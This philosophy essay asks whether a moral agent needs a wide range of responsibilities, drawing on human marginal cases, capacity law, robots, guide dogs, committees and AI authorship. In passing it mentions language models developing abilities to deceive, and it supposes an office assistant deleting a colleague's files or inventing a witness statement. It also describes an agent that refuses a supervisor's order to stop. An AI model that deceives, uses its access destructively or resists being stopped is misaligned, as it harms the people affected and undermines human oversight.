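Vargas (2013), in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility*, gives circumstances a larger role. He argues that psychological research on how strongly situations affect behaviour threatens theories based on responsiveness to reasons, and that these theories can be defended only by giving up some familiar assumptions.

In *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility*, Holroyd identifies two of the assumptions that Vargas rejects. One is that a person's capacity to respond to reasons does not depend on their surroundings. The other is that this capacity consists of a single psychological structure. Seeing that a friend is upset, recognising that somebody has a right and working out that one has a duty may all use different abilities, and a situation may impair one without impairing the others. One of Vargas's examples is stereotype threat, in which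 people perform worse after being reminded of a stereotype about their group. Psychologists have since disputed how strong this effect is, but exhaustion or a shouting crowd would illustrate the same point.

According to Vargas, if a situation impairs someone's sensitivity to moral considerations badly enough, she isn't a responsible agent in that situation. He distinguishes this from being a responsible agent with an excuse. He thinks praise and blame are justified by helping people become more sensitive to moral considerations, so the sensitivity required for responsible agency depends on which standard would best help them do so. Holroyd observes that responsible agency becomes "patchy" on this view.

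Vargas's view conflicts with Gudmunsen's first premise, that moral agency is a resilient status, because it implies that someone could lose responsible agency by walking into a room and regain it by walking out. His view also gives some support to the idea that robots with narrow responsibilities can be moral agents. If human agency consists of patches, a robot with one patch differs from us in how many it has. But the robot would still need some sensitivity to moral considerations within that patch, and praise and blame could hardly cultivate this if its behaviour changed only when its manufacturer sent an update.

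Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit also think that responsibility depends on other people, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They count the ability to become sensitive to new reasons as part of a person's capacity, and compare it to an immune system's ability to adapt to new diseases. We become sensitive to new reasons partly by caring what others think of our conduct. If a man doesn't notice that his jokes humiliate a colleague, but would notice once she complained, he already has the relevant capacity. Holroyd defends a version of this view, but points out that it is optimistic about the people we spend time with. For example, the man's friends may all find the jokes funny.

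McGeer and Pettit's picture probably fits most adults best. As Vargas says, people can respond to some things and not others at a given moment. But they can learn to respond to much of what they miss, and this ability is fairly general. A defender of breadth could require this ability instead of a wide range, but that would be a requirement about learning.

### Children, psychopathy, intellectual disability and dementia

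People often feel ambivalent about how responsible someone with dementia or psychopathy is. Shoemaker, in *Responsibility From the Margins*, takes this as a sign that such people are responsible in some ways and not in others. He distinguishes three kinds of responsibility by what we assess when we react to people. Attributability concerns their character, answerability their judgment, and accountability their regard for others. Each kind requires different capacities, so a person can lack one kind of responsibility and still have the others.

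Shoemaker's categories are also useful for older children, though he didn't design the theory for them. Suppose a ten-year-old goes off to play and forgets to feed her rabbit. Her father can ask her why, and she can see that her answer is bad, so she is at least partly answerable. If she is sorry because the rabbit was hungry, and not just because she is in trouble, she has some of the regard for others that accountability requires. Her character is still forming, so it would be premature to call her a careless person. Brink and Nelkin mention the common advice that parents should disapprove of what a child did without blaming the child, which suggests that people see accountability as incomplete at this age.

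So the girl seems to have some responsibility in a few areas of life several years before she has an adult's range of responsibilities. Gudmunsen accepts that children are not yet moral agents. This is defensible, since hardly anyone treats a ten-year-old as a full member of the moral community. But it implies that either a being can be a little to blame for letting a rabbit go hungry without being a moral agent, or moral agency comes in degrees.

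*Are Psychopaths Responsible?* describes psychopathy as a matter of degree, with features that include lying, impulsiveness and a profound lack of empathy and guilt. Psychopaths are clearly responsible in the sense of attributability, because their cruelty expresses their character. Shoemaker doubts that they are accountable, because someone without empathy may be unable to take other people's feelings as reasons.

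Psychopaths may fail to understand other people's feelings or merely fail to share them, and the difference matters here. Someone who knows that a remark will hurt, and why people object to being hurt, might recognise the moral reason not to make it without being moved by that reason. Brink and Nelkin suspect that severe psychopathy impairs responsiveness to reasons without eliminating it. They also note that psychologists disagree about whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions.

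A psychopath may be able to run a company, drive a lorry and look after a building. He may know about and be able to control as wide a range of things as anyone. If he isn't a moral agent, it is because he fails to appreciate moral reasons in everything he does, and counting his activities would miss this. His case supports measuring range by moral reasons, and it shows that a wide range of activities is not enough for moral agency.

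Shoemaker finds that people with mild intellectual disabilities have difficulty mainly with judgment. A man with such a disability might be unable to follow a loan agreement or compare two job offers, yet know that he hurt his sister by mocking her in front of her friends, feel bad about it and apologise. His answerability is limited, at least for complicated decisions, but it seems right for his sister to resent what he did and to accept the apology, because he can be accountable for cruelty without being able to make such decisions.

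The breadth condition is most likely to exclude people wrongly in cases like this. Like Ben, who could no longer work with official documents, the man would probably fail if the standard were the average adult. Wrongly excluding him would also do practical harm. *Disability and Moral Responsibility in The Oxford Encyclopedia of Disability Studies* (2025) points out that practices of responsibility structure people's relationships and affect how institutions treat them. A family who stopped regarding the man as a moral agent might no longer ask for his side of a story. The encyclopedia entry also asks what disabled people think about their own agency, which nobody can learn by comparing them with the average adult.

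A change in the man's surroundings could widen the range of his responsibility. In *Building Better Beings*, Vargas uses the term "moral ecology" for the circumstances that help people act with concern for morality. A loan agreement in plain English would slightly improve this man's moral ecology. Shoemaker (2018), in *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins*, describes a comparable case in some autistic people, who can decide well what to do once they have all the facts but struggle to recognise those that involve reading other people. A colleague who says "she's upset because you left early" may supply all the information they lacked. It would be odd if such a remark turned someone into a moral agent, which suggests that the person already was one.

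People in the moderate and late stages of Alzheimer's disease can still be kind, even though they may be unable to make good decisions about their own future. Suppose a woman in a care home pats the hand of a crying neighbour and gives him her biscuit. Her kindness expresses her character, and it makes sense to admire her for it, but nobody would ask her to justify how she weighed his needs against her own. Her accountability for snapping at a nurse may vary from day to day, depending on whether she can see that she has upset somebody.

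In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) replies to Shoemaker by defending a unified account of responsibility, on which being responsible for something means being open to a demand to justify it. On this account, the woman might no longer be responsible for her kindness, even though it is a lovely trait. Philosophers who disagree about whether she is responsible for it may therefore agree about all her abilities.

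Gudmunsen gives dementia as an example of a change large enough to end moral agency. This is surely right for severe dementia, but most people lose their abilities gradually. If moral agency required ten kinds of responsibility, the woman would have stopped being a moral agent on the day she went from ten to nine, perhaps because she could no longer manage her pills. Yet she would have been just as much to blame for a spiteful remark that evening as for one the evening before. The breadth condition is consistent with this, but it implies that her status changed because of an event that left her other responsibilities unchanged.

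### How the law tests capacity

Lawyers have turned these differences of degree into decisions in several ways. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales to people aged sixteen and over, requires a separate judgment about each decision. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make it at the time. To make a decision, they must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. The same person may be unable to decide whether to sell a house but able to decide where to spend Christmas. Assessors must presume that people have capacity until there is evidence that they don't, and may not infer that they lack it just because a decision is unwise.

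The insanity defence concerns a particular past act. Under the M'Naghten rule of 1843, a court considers whether the defendant could tell right from wrong at the time. The American Model Penal Code has a broader test, which also excuses people who lacked substantial capacity to conform their conduct to the law. Brink and Nelkin prefer the broader test because it covers both parts of normative competence, the ability to tell right from wrong and the ability to control oneself. *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023) contains a reply to Brink that disputes whether self-control should be a separate criterion. Under either test, a woman who was insane when she set fire to a barn may be sane at her trial, and responsible for a theft she committed the year before.

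In England and Wales, a child under ten can't be guilty of any crime, no matter how clever the child is or how obvious the wrong. Until 1998, prosecutors of children aged ten to thirteen also had to show that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. Age limits also differ between activities, so a seventeen-year-old may drive a car but not buy a beer in a pub.

The breadth condition works rather like the age of criminal responsibility. Both apply a single judgement about the whole agent to everything the agent does. Legislators have good reasons for such a rule, because it is easy to apply, hard to manipulate, and spares young children a trial. None of these reasons shows that a child changes in an important way on reaching a particular age, such as ten. If moral agency is a fact about an agent and not an administrative convenience, judgements about it should match the agent's abilities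 more closely.

Responsibility for particular acts is much more like capacity under the 2005 Act or sanity at the time of a crime. The Act is an imperfect model because it concerns who may make a decision, not who deserves blame. Wikler's worry about how difficult a society makes its tasks also applies directly to it. But its structure resembles how we treat one another. We presume that an adult can answer for more or less anything, and make exceptions for particular matters when we find a reason. Someone's status as a moral agent may be little more than their entitlement to this presumption.

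If so, breadth of responsibility matters after all, because it justifies presuming so much about a new neighbour. The cleaning robot wouldn't be entitled to that presumption even if it turned out to be responsible for floors. But this is a weak reason to deny that it could be a moral agent with respect to floors, since under the Act a person can lack capacity in one area and keep it in others.

### What narrow human cases can show about robots

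The people in these examples have narrow responsibilities for reasons that don't apply to the floor robot. Fred has a general capacity that fear blocks in one area, much as chains block the prisoner's. The ten-year-old is acquiring a general capacity, and the woman in the care home had one for most of her life. The man who can't follow a loan agreement already has a wide moral understanding. The robot may never have had such a capacity or understanding, and nothing is blocking it from using one.

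People with the most profound intellectual disabilities may never acquire a general capacity either, but most philosophers regard them as moral patients and not as moral agents, so they aren't examples of narrow responsibility. It is hard to find anyone who has only ever been capable of responsibility for one kind of thing. This may be because moral understanding is general by nature, in which case a robot couldn't have a narrow version of it, or only because of how people grow up. Children learn about promises, pain and fairness together, and engineers might be able to separate them. A calculator can do long division without most of the skills people learn on the way to it. Those who think moral understanding is general will answer that a calculator doesn't understand division, and the human cases can't show whether a narrow robot would likewise lack moral understanding.

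An agent's history might also matter in its own right. Fischer and Ravizza hold that nobody is morally responsible without first going through a process of taking responsibility, which includes coming to see oneself as a fair target for praise and blame. The woman in the care home did this long ago, and the robot never has. But if we admire her for giving away her biscuit because of what she can still notice and care about, then a machine that could notice and care about the same things would seem to deserve the same admiration, whatever its past abilities. If we admire her partly because of who she used to be, her past breadth matters, but the breadth condition concerns an agent's present capacities, and by that standard she may have no more range than the machine.

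## Robots, working animals and organisations with a single area of responsibility

People build machines, train dogs and set up committees to do a single job. Human beings don't seem to provide a counterexample to the breadth condition, but a machine, dog or committee would if it could be to blame for doing its job badly.

A machine with a single area of responsibility could arguably be a moral agent. When we decide whether a cleaner is to blame for a wet corridor, we ask about the cleaner's control, knowledge and grasp of moral reasons, not whether the cleaner could also keep a secret or bring up a child. If a machine met the same conditions, it would be arbitrary to excuse it because it could never have been to blame for anything else. And if it is to blame for the corridor, it seems to be a moral agent with respect to corridors.

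### Nyholm's ladder of agency

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) describes increasingly sophisticated kinds of agency and leaves room for agents with a narrow range. Nyholm illustrates the simplest kind with a robot imagined by Philip Pettit, which moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts each one it finds in a bucket. For all we know, it can do nothing else. Nyholm calls this domain-specific basic agency, which means pursuing goals on the basis of representations within a limited area.

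An agent with domain-specific principled agency also follows rules about how it may pursue its goals. A footballer, for example, tries to get the ball into the net without carrying it there. In supervised and deferential agency, an authority such as a referee watches the agent and can stop it or take over. At the highest level, domain-specific responsible agency, an agent can understand criticism of its conduct and can defend or change that conduct in the light of principles. A deferential agent has to stop when its supervisor tells it to, but a responsible agent may refuse by citing rules that it thinks its critics should accept too, which puts it on a more equal footing with them.

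Nyholm applies the term "domain-specific" to all four kinds of agency, including responsible agency. He doesn't argue that anything has responsible agency in only one area, but the definition makes sense, and it describes exactly the kind of agent that the breadth condition would exclude.

He then compares an automated car with a small child. The car uses sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to drive to its destination. It follows traffic rules, and its passenger or the engineers monitoring it can overrule it. But it can't discuss the reasons for and against what it does, so it isn't a responsible agent. (Conversational AI can now give reasons, though that doesn't mean it acted on them.) The child crosses the room to reach a toy, obeys house rules and answers to its parents, but probably can't yet debate the merits of its actions either.

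| Agent | Pursues goals | Follows rules | Defers to a supervisor | Can defend or revise its conduct when criticised | Range of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit's robot | Yes | No | No | No | One task |
| Automated car | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Traffic |
| Small child | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Much of daily life |
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Open-ended |

The child's agency is much less domain-specific than the car's. The child can play, hide, comfort a friend and hit its sister, yet on Nyholm's account it is no more a responsible agent than the car. Being able to act in many areas is therefore not enough for responsibility.

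A defender of the breadth condition can accept this, since the condition is only a necessary one. But the comparison suggests that breadth is the wrong thing to look for. If engineers taught the car to mow lawns, deliver parcels and clear snow, it could act in several areas but still wouldn't be responsible in any of them. It would lack what the next level requires, and adding more areas wouldn't bring it any closer.

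Nyholm compares people who use robots to an adult who robs a bank with a child. If the robbery was the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. Nyholm concludes that people who use robots are usually in the adult's position, because they choose the goal, supervise the work and can stop it. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus in February 2016, the company accepted some of the responsibility. After a fatal crash that May, Tesla insisted that the customer is always in control. The companies disagreed about which humans are responsible, but neither suggested that the car was responsible.

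Nearly every single-purpose machine works under supervision towards a goal that someone else chose. This doesn't settle whether the machine could also be responsible. A gardener who rakes leaves for an employer is in the same position, but is still to blame for raking them into the neighbour's pond.

### A car that could answer for its driving

Suppose that engineers move the car up the ladder instead of adding new tasks. It brakes hard for a dog, and a passenger hurts her neck. When she complains, the car takes in what she says, explains why it thought the dog's life was worth a jolt, and accepts that it should have been going more slowly on a street next to a park. From then on, it slows down near parks. Although it can do nothing but drive, this car would have domain-specific responsible agency, and it is probably as strong a counterexample to the breadth condition as anyone could describe.

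Engineers may have reasons to build robots that resemble moral agents with a narrow range of responsibility. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that designers should aim to make autonomous military robots sensitive to the moral considerations relevant to their domain of operation, and responsive to human criticism and blame. A robot that clears mines would not need moral views on matters unrelated to that work, such as marriage.

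But passengers don't complain only about braking. One says the car had promised to get him to the hospital by nine. Another objects that it told her employer where she had been, or drove her past the house of a violent ex-husband. To answer them, the car has to understand promises, privacy and fear. If it does, it is like the machine that controls the dam, which understands many moral reasons but can act on them in only a few ways. If it can deal only with complaints about braking, we may doubt that it understands even those. So the car is a convincing counterexample to the claim that moral agents need a minimum range of actions, but not to the claim that they need to understand a minimum range of moral reasons.

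### Guide dogs and robot carers

People already praise dogs for doing single jobs. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, uses guide dogs to argue against the view that technology is always a mere tool and that only the people behind it deserve praise or blame. When a dog leads a blind person safely across town, we admire the dog as well as the trainer's skill. Sullins offers two possible explanations. Anything that does its job well may share in the job's moral value. More controversially, the dog may have enough wants and autonomy of its own to have rights and "possibly some meagre moral responsibilities".

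The cautious explanation doesn't support the case for narrow moral agents, because it applies equally well to a good white cane. The bolder one needs evidence that the dog responds to moral reasons. Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a "forward" command when a car is coming. This looks like concern for the owner, but it may only be a trained habit. The evidence would be stronger if the dog also held back a stranger whom nobody had trained it to protect.

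Sullins thinks that robots can be moral agents without being persons, provided they have autonomy, intentions and a position of responsibility. A robot is autonomous, in his sense, if nobody is directly controlling it, which excludes remote-controlled machines. It has intentions if its behaviour is so complex that we have to explain it by a disposition to do good or harm. It is in a position of responsibility if we can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has a responsibility to some other moral agent. The robot's beliefs and intentions may be merely apparent, and it doesn't have to be conscious.

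Sullins's main example is a robot that looks after elderly people. If it carried out a nurse's duties without direct control, seemed to act deliberately, and understood its part in the health system's responsibility to its patient, it would be a moral agent. He stressed that nobody could yet buy such a machine. His conditions don't include a range of responsibilities, so one job would apparently be enough.

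But nursing is a broad job. A nurse has to think about pain, consent, dignity, confidentiality and fairness between patients, so a robot that did all of it would have a wide range of responsibility on any reasonable count. A machine that only handed out pills would be a better test of a narrow robot, but we could explain everything it did by its timetable, without assuming any sense of responsibility. Sullins's conditions therefore tend to exclude very narrow machines, even though they don't mention breadth. They needn't exclude all of them, though. A chess program does only one thing, but it is hard to describe its play without saying what it is trying to do.

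Opponents of robot moral agency object to robots being programmed, not to their having narrow responsibilities. Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory robot PERI can either hold a globe or drop it, and dropping it represents doing something wrong. Bringsjord denies that PERI is a moral agent because programmers wrote the program that makes the choice, and adding a random element would not make the choice PERI's own. The same objection would apply to a robot with a thousand options. Sullins replies that upbringing and culture program human beings too.

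In *Probing Networked Agency*, Balogh (2019) accepts that a guide dog can bear some responsibility but denies that a robot can. Dogs have dispositions that precede human intervention, whereas people make a machine's entire nature. As evidence, Balogh points out that dogs of the same breed behave alike in very different homes. Training and selective breeding only shape what was already there. A robot that learns differs from a trained dog because people also designed how it learns.

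Breeders produced many of the differences between breeds, so the fact that collies inherit the urge to herd is weak evidence that the urge is free of human influence. Even if Balogh is right that responsibility requires a nature of one's own, having one is not enough. Wolves have one, and hardly anyone thinks that a wolf is morally to blame for killing a sheep. The dog might therefore fail to meet some other requirement. But Balogh and Sullins disagree only about origins. Both are willing to give a share of responsibility to an animal that will never have anything like a human being's range.

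Balogh also worries that someone who killed their spouse by hijacking the spouse's self-driving car might escape some of the blame by passing it to the car. This would be a mistake even if the car were a moral agent, because there isn't a fixed amount of blame to share out. Two people who plan a murder together can both be fully to blame. Sullins himself recommends treating machines less capable than his ideal carer as we treat guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to the people who chose to own and use them.

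Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* replaces yes-or-no conditions with a property that comes in degrees, "autonomous power", which is roughly how much an agent can do on its own. He uses it to identify the robots that call for moral consideration. He argues that autonomous power, and especially the ability to learn, is decisive for assigning responsibility to robots. As autonomous power increases, he expects people to start blaming robots for their actions.

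"How much an agent can do on its own" could mean how many things it can do or how little help it needs. Compare a household robot that follows fixed instructions for twelve chores with a mine-clearing robot that has learned without help to recognise new kinds of mine. The household robot does more things, but the mine-clearing robot is more independent. If learning matters most, the mine-clearing robot is the better candidate for responsibility, despite its single task. Hellström's prediction is also about what people will do, and people already get angry at machines with narrow functions, such as printers.

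### Answerable but not accountable

A machine's responsibility might be limited in kind as well as in range. The machine could have one kind of responsibility and lack another, like the people in Shoemaker's marginal cases.

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) draws on theories of human responsibility to show how people might hold AI systems responsible. He looks for general mechanisms that would work on many different things, and concedes that the result is less robust than the responsibility of natural moral agents. One such mechanism is sanctions. We fine companies even though they are unlikely to respond as a guilty person would, and correcting a machine that learns may similarly improve its behaviour. Tigard adds that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system that has surpassed humans in general intelligence. If so, this modest form of accountability suits narrow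 machines better than broad ones, the opposite of what the breadth condition would lead us to expect.

We can improve something's behaviour without blaming it, though, as when we house-train a puppy. In a follow-up article, Tigard explains that he relies on two competing views of responsibility. On the first, responsibility consists of facts we can discover objectively, and on the second, it depends on how people react to an agent and interact with it. A sanction's success is weak evidence of responsibility on the first view but may be stronger evidence on the second.

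Kropf (2026) argues in *Should Care Robots Answer?* that robots in care homes can be answerable without being accountable. He imagines a robot called NAO that leads a discussion among residents and reveals personal information about one of them, Tom. If another resident had done this, Tom could demand an explanation, because the disclosure affected his interests. Kropf sees no reason why Tom should lose that right because a robot did it. The robot would have to explain what guided its action, but would not have to give a complete causal history. Its programmed priorities and learned patterns can play the part that reasons play for a person.

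Someone can be answerable for an unintentional action. In another of Kropf's examples, a robot bumps into a nurse, who then bumps into a patient holding hot coffee. The patient can fairly ask the nurse for an explanation, and may only learn from the answer that it was an accident. For similar reasons, Kropf thinks we can ask NAO to explain itself without first establishing what it intended. He also rejects Hakli and Mäkelä's argument from design.

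But Kropf denies that today's care robots are accountable. They feel no remorse, can't meaningfully accept a sanction, and lack capacities that people usually associate with moral agency. Their answers are also limited, because a good explanation must be sincere and appeal to moral standards that others could accept. Designers can supply the standards, but sincerity is harder to achieve. A robot is sincere in a minimal sense if what it says reliably reflects the processes that guided it. Full sincerity also requires the speaker to reflect on its reasons and stand by them, which Kropf thinks no current system can do.

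One of Kropf's examples shows that even minimal sincerity is difficult for a robot. NAO might display the words "I didn't mean to make you angry." Unless something in the robot represented Tom's anger as an outcome to avoid, that sentence would not describe anything that guided its action. "I repeated it because nobody had marked it as private" would be less comforting but more sincere. Kropf also thinks we can rule out deliberate deception by care robots, partly because of their technical limitations. This is optimistic for robots that run on language models, since Hagendorff reported in 2024 that such models had developed abilities to deceive.

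This may also make answerability too easy to achieve. A printer that displays "paper jam in tray 2" reliably explains why it stopped, and the jam may affect our interests. Kropf could reply that the printer, unlike NAO, has no social role and no relationship with anyone. He needs a reply like this because he accepts that the practice of demanding explanations is part of what makes an agent answerable.

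If Kropf is right, the breadth condition is incomplete. R(x) was the set of action types for which x could be responsible, but each kind of responsibility gives a different set. Suppose a care robot can explain its conduct in nine matters, including medicines, meals, visitors and privacy, but is not accountable for any of them. If the threshold is five, the robot passes when we count answerability and fails when we count accountability. Accountability seems the natural choice, since moral agents are usually open to praise and blame. The robot then fails whatever the threshold, because its range is empty.

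### Committees and companies

Organisations may be the best candidates for agents with a single area of responsibility, because people already blame them. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, requires a responsible agent to have control, intentions and knowledge, and explains how an organisation can have all three. For example, a chemicals company can compare dumping waste in a river with paying for proper disposal, choose dumping to save money, and have policies that identify pollution as a harm. Following List and Pettit, he thinks voting procedures can turn members' opinions into decisions that belong to the group.

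A group's judgement can differ from that of every one of its members, as in this invented example of a kind that List and Pettit discuss. Three people sit on a committee whose only task is to license fairground rides. A ride may open if its bolts are sound, its brakes are sound and its operator is properly trained. The committee votes on each point separately, so it can license a ride that every member would reject, if each member objects on a different point.

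| Member | Bolts sound? | Brakes sound? | Operator trained? | Own view: should the ride open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Omar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Petra | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Committee** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the committee licenses the ride, although all three members think it should stay shut. If the ride then injures someone, each member can truthfully say they thought it should stay shut. This can make it seem that the committee itself must be to blame.

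In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reject this kind of inference, which the philosopher David Copp used to argue that organisations are moral agents. Sometimes a bad outcome is nobody's fault, or people are to blame only indirectly, as whoever wrote the committee's voting rules might be. However much we want someone to blame, the committee is a moral agent only if it can respond to moral reasons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mostly assume that organisations can do this and that autonomous machines can't.

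If the committee can respond to moral reasons, its narrow charter doesn't seem to excuse it. In Courtenage's example, someone secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that make Z suffer, but leaves Y free to choose between emptying Z's bank account and damaging Z's reputation. Y can still be responsible for the theft if it is what Y really wanted to do. Implanting someone's intentions removes their responsibility, but limiting their options need not. Similarly, a university whose charter confines it to education can't take up gold mining, but it can be to blame for how it treats its students.

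However, the committee has more responsibilities than its charter lists. It could take a bribe, lie to a journalist, break a promise to hear an appeal, publish an applicant's medical records or refuse licences to foreigners. The fact that it deals only with rides would not excuse any of these. Its members can see that these acts are wrong because they already know about honesty and fairness. So an organisation with one purpose can have a wide hidden range of responsibility.

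Courtenage similarly relies on organisations' members to distinguish organisations from machines. Like Hakli and Mäkelä, he thinks a machine's design excuses it, much as secret manipulation would excuse a person. Organisations have designs too, but their members have free will that the design doesn't control. A company's board can, for example, adopt new environmental aims. A machine has users and developers but doesn't consist of them. According to Courtenage, Stephanie Collins also thinks organisations can be responsible only because some of their members have moral self-awareness.

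Courtenage allows a possible exception for machines with a weak design, such as a robot that has the general goal of making people happy and must learn for itself how to do so. Breadth therefore matters indirectly. On his view, a floor robot is excused because its designers specified its goals closely, and its narrowness is only a result of this close specification.

We can test whether the committee's hidden range matters by taking it away. Suppose the members never meet. Each ticks boxes on a form with three questions and posts it to a clerk, who adds up the votes. They know nothing about the ride except what is on the form, and they can't add comments or change the rules. If this committee licensed a dangerous ride, it would be odd to resent the committee and more sensible to look for whoever set it up. If the members could instead discuss anything that bears on the ride, such as a frightened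 operator or toddlers in the queue, blaming the committee would make sense again, even though it could still only grant or refuse a licence.

Even this second committee would fail a test of human equivalence. On the list of ten areas of life that gave Asha 10 and Ben 7, it might score 1, because it looks after the safety of rides as others look after buildings. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would not see this as a problem, because they object to treating humans as the standard for other agents. They think a young child is often a better comparison than an adult for a machine that can't respond to moral reasons.

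They suggest looking for "control gaps" instead. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. How much it should have depends on the circumstances and the risks it poses to others. For narrow machines, this means comparing what a machine can affect with the reasons it can take into account, rather than applying a fixed threshold. A floor robot that can block a fire exit but can't recognise one has a control gap. A well-run licensing committee may have none, while a government with thousands of responsibilities may have an enormous one.

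This doesn't show which agents are moral agents. Engineers could close the robot's control gap by making it avoid fire exits, even if it doesn't understand why, or the manager could put a person in charge of it. But when someone is deciding whether to let a robot clean a building unattended, its control gaps probably matter more than how many kinds of responsibility it could bear.

### Authorship and single duties

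People also assign responsibilities one role at a time, and authorship is a current example. In *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, Moruzzi (2026) treats authorship as a role that carries responsibility for certain kinds of outcome. She finds three conditions for authorship in copyright law: an author must intend to make a work of the relevant kind, guide how it turns out, and express a point of view in it that others can attribute to the author and question. For *Red Wall*, the artist Andy Goldsworthy covered a gallery wall with wet clay, which cracked as it dried. A dried-up lake bed may crack in much the same way, but unlike the wall, it has no author who can explain why it looks as it does.

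In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), an American appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was an AI system, the Creativity Machine. The office requires authors to be human, which Moruzzi interprets as a proxy for her three conditions rather than a restriction to one species. In her view, current AI systems don't qualify because nobody has shown that they meet the conditions. A robotic plasterer might control the humidity of a gallery more precisely than Goldsworthy could, but people would have calibrated and supervised it. None of the conditions concerns the range of an agent's responsibility, so a machine that could intend, guide and stand by its sonnets would apparently be their author even if it could be responsible for nothing else.

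In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) begin with the agent instead of the role. They discuss AI systems that can plan and carry out scientific research with little supervision. The author of a scientific paper has to consent to its publication, answer questions about it, correct mistakes and respond to accusations of misconduct. They argue that only moral agents can be authors, and that moral agents must understand their duties and have an internal motivation to fulfil them. They find too little evidence that current AI research agents meet either condition. If such a system has done nearly all the work on a paper, they would have the humans contribute more instead of naming the system as an author.

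Some of these tasks, considered individually, don't seem to require a moral agent. An AI system could answer a reader's question about the data or draft a correction, but it is much harder to see how it could deserve blame for inventing results. A machine might therefore perform several of an author's duties without having those duties itself, just as a secretary can send an apology that somebody else owes. Resnik and colleagues have a good reason for wanting a human to be accountable for the whole paper, since readers need someone who can't say that the faulty part was another party's job.

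The law divides such responsibilities more freely. As Resnik and colleagues point out, American companies have had legal rights for more than 130 years and can own patents, but can't be inventors. They can, however, count as authors when they hire people to create works. A legislature could similarly give AI systems a single legal duty, such as a duty on care robots to report signs of abuse, without making them legal persons in any other respect. It would not have to decide first how many other duties the robots could bear.

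This would show little about whether the robots were moral agents. Resnik and colleagues note that making something legal doesn't make it ethical, and a statute can't make a robot deserve blame either. The legislature would also have to decide what happened when a robot broke its duty. A robot without money can't pay a fine, so a court might order repairs, withdraw it from service or make its owner pay. Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell or use AI agents to try to avoid liability, which could create pressure to give the agents legal status. For example, a care home whose robot had failed to report a resident's bruises would have an interest in arguing that the duty was the robot's alone.

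## Tests of how widely AI systems can act and respond to moral reasons

In 2023, Gudmunsen contrasted adaptable human beings with a floor-cleaning robot. Most machines at the time were clearly more like the robot, and many still are. But some AI programs now do many kinds of work, so it is less obvious that they would fail the breadth condition.

### What one machine can do

Office-cleaning robots remain narrow, but household robots are becoming less so. In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a control model for wheeled robots with arms. The robots tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data, though they made mistakes. Working in an unfamiliar home is better evidence of adaptability than doing many chores in one laboratory, where a robot may succeed only because it was trained in that same room.

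Later that year, 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid called NEO, and said that human operators could guide it remotely through chores it hadn't learned. If an operator steers the robot's arm into a vase, the operator is in control, even though the robot is doing the chore. Counting a robot's chores therefore overstates its possible responsibilities unless the count excludes chores that people steer.

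Software agents have a much wider range. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent achievements of large language models, including gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality, such models are well above the single-task level, though they can't do physical tasks such as mopping a corridor without a body.

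### From tasks to responsibilities

A list of the tasks an agent can perform is a poor guide to R(x), the set of actions for which x could be responsible. An agent may perform a task without meeting the control and knowledge conditions, or without responding to any moral reason that bears on it. For example, a program that can translate a will, a love letter and a ransom note may have no responsibilities if it treats all three simply as text.

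*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but whose objectives and limits come from human design and use. The term doesn't imply moral responsibility. An agentic tool could in principle do every job in an office and still have an empty R(x).

A list of tasks can also leave out harmful things a system can do. A list for an office assistant would not usually include deleting a colleague's files or inventing a witness statement, but an assistant with access to files and web forms can do both. If it can be responsible for anything, each new tool may add several kinds of wrongdoing to its range of responsibility.

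### Being right every time

Kelly and colleagues tested how consistently AI models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts and gave each prompt to 18 models six times. From the results, they estimated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row.

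The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got all sixteen answers right in only 86% of families. That is still more than if their mistakes were scattered at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of tries, so with randomly scattered mistakes it would have gotten all sixteen answers right in about 70% of families (0.978^16). It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in a few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times and half from prompts that it sometimes got right.

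The two kinds of failure affect responsibility differently. A model that always miscounts overlapping keys seems to lack an ability, and people who lack an ability often have an excuse. A model that counts them correctly four times out of six has the ability but doesn't use it reliably. People who fail this way are often to blame, since they could have taken more care.

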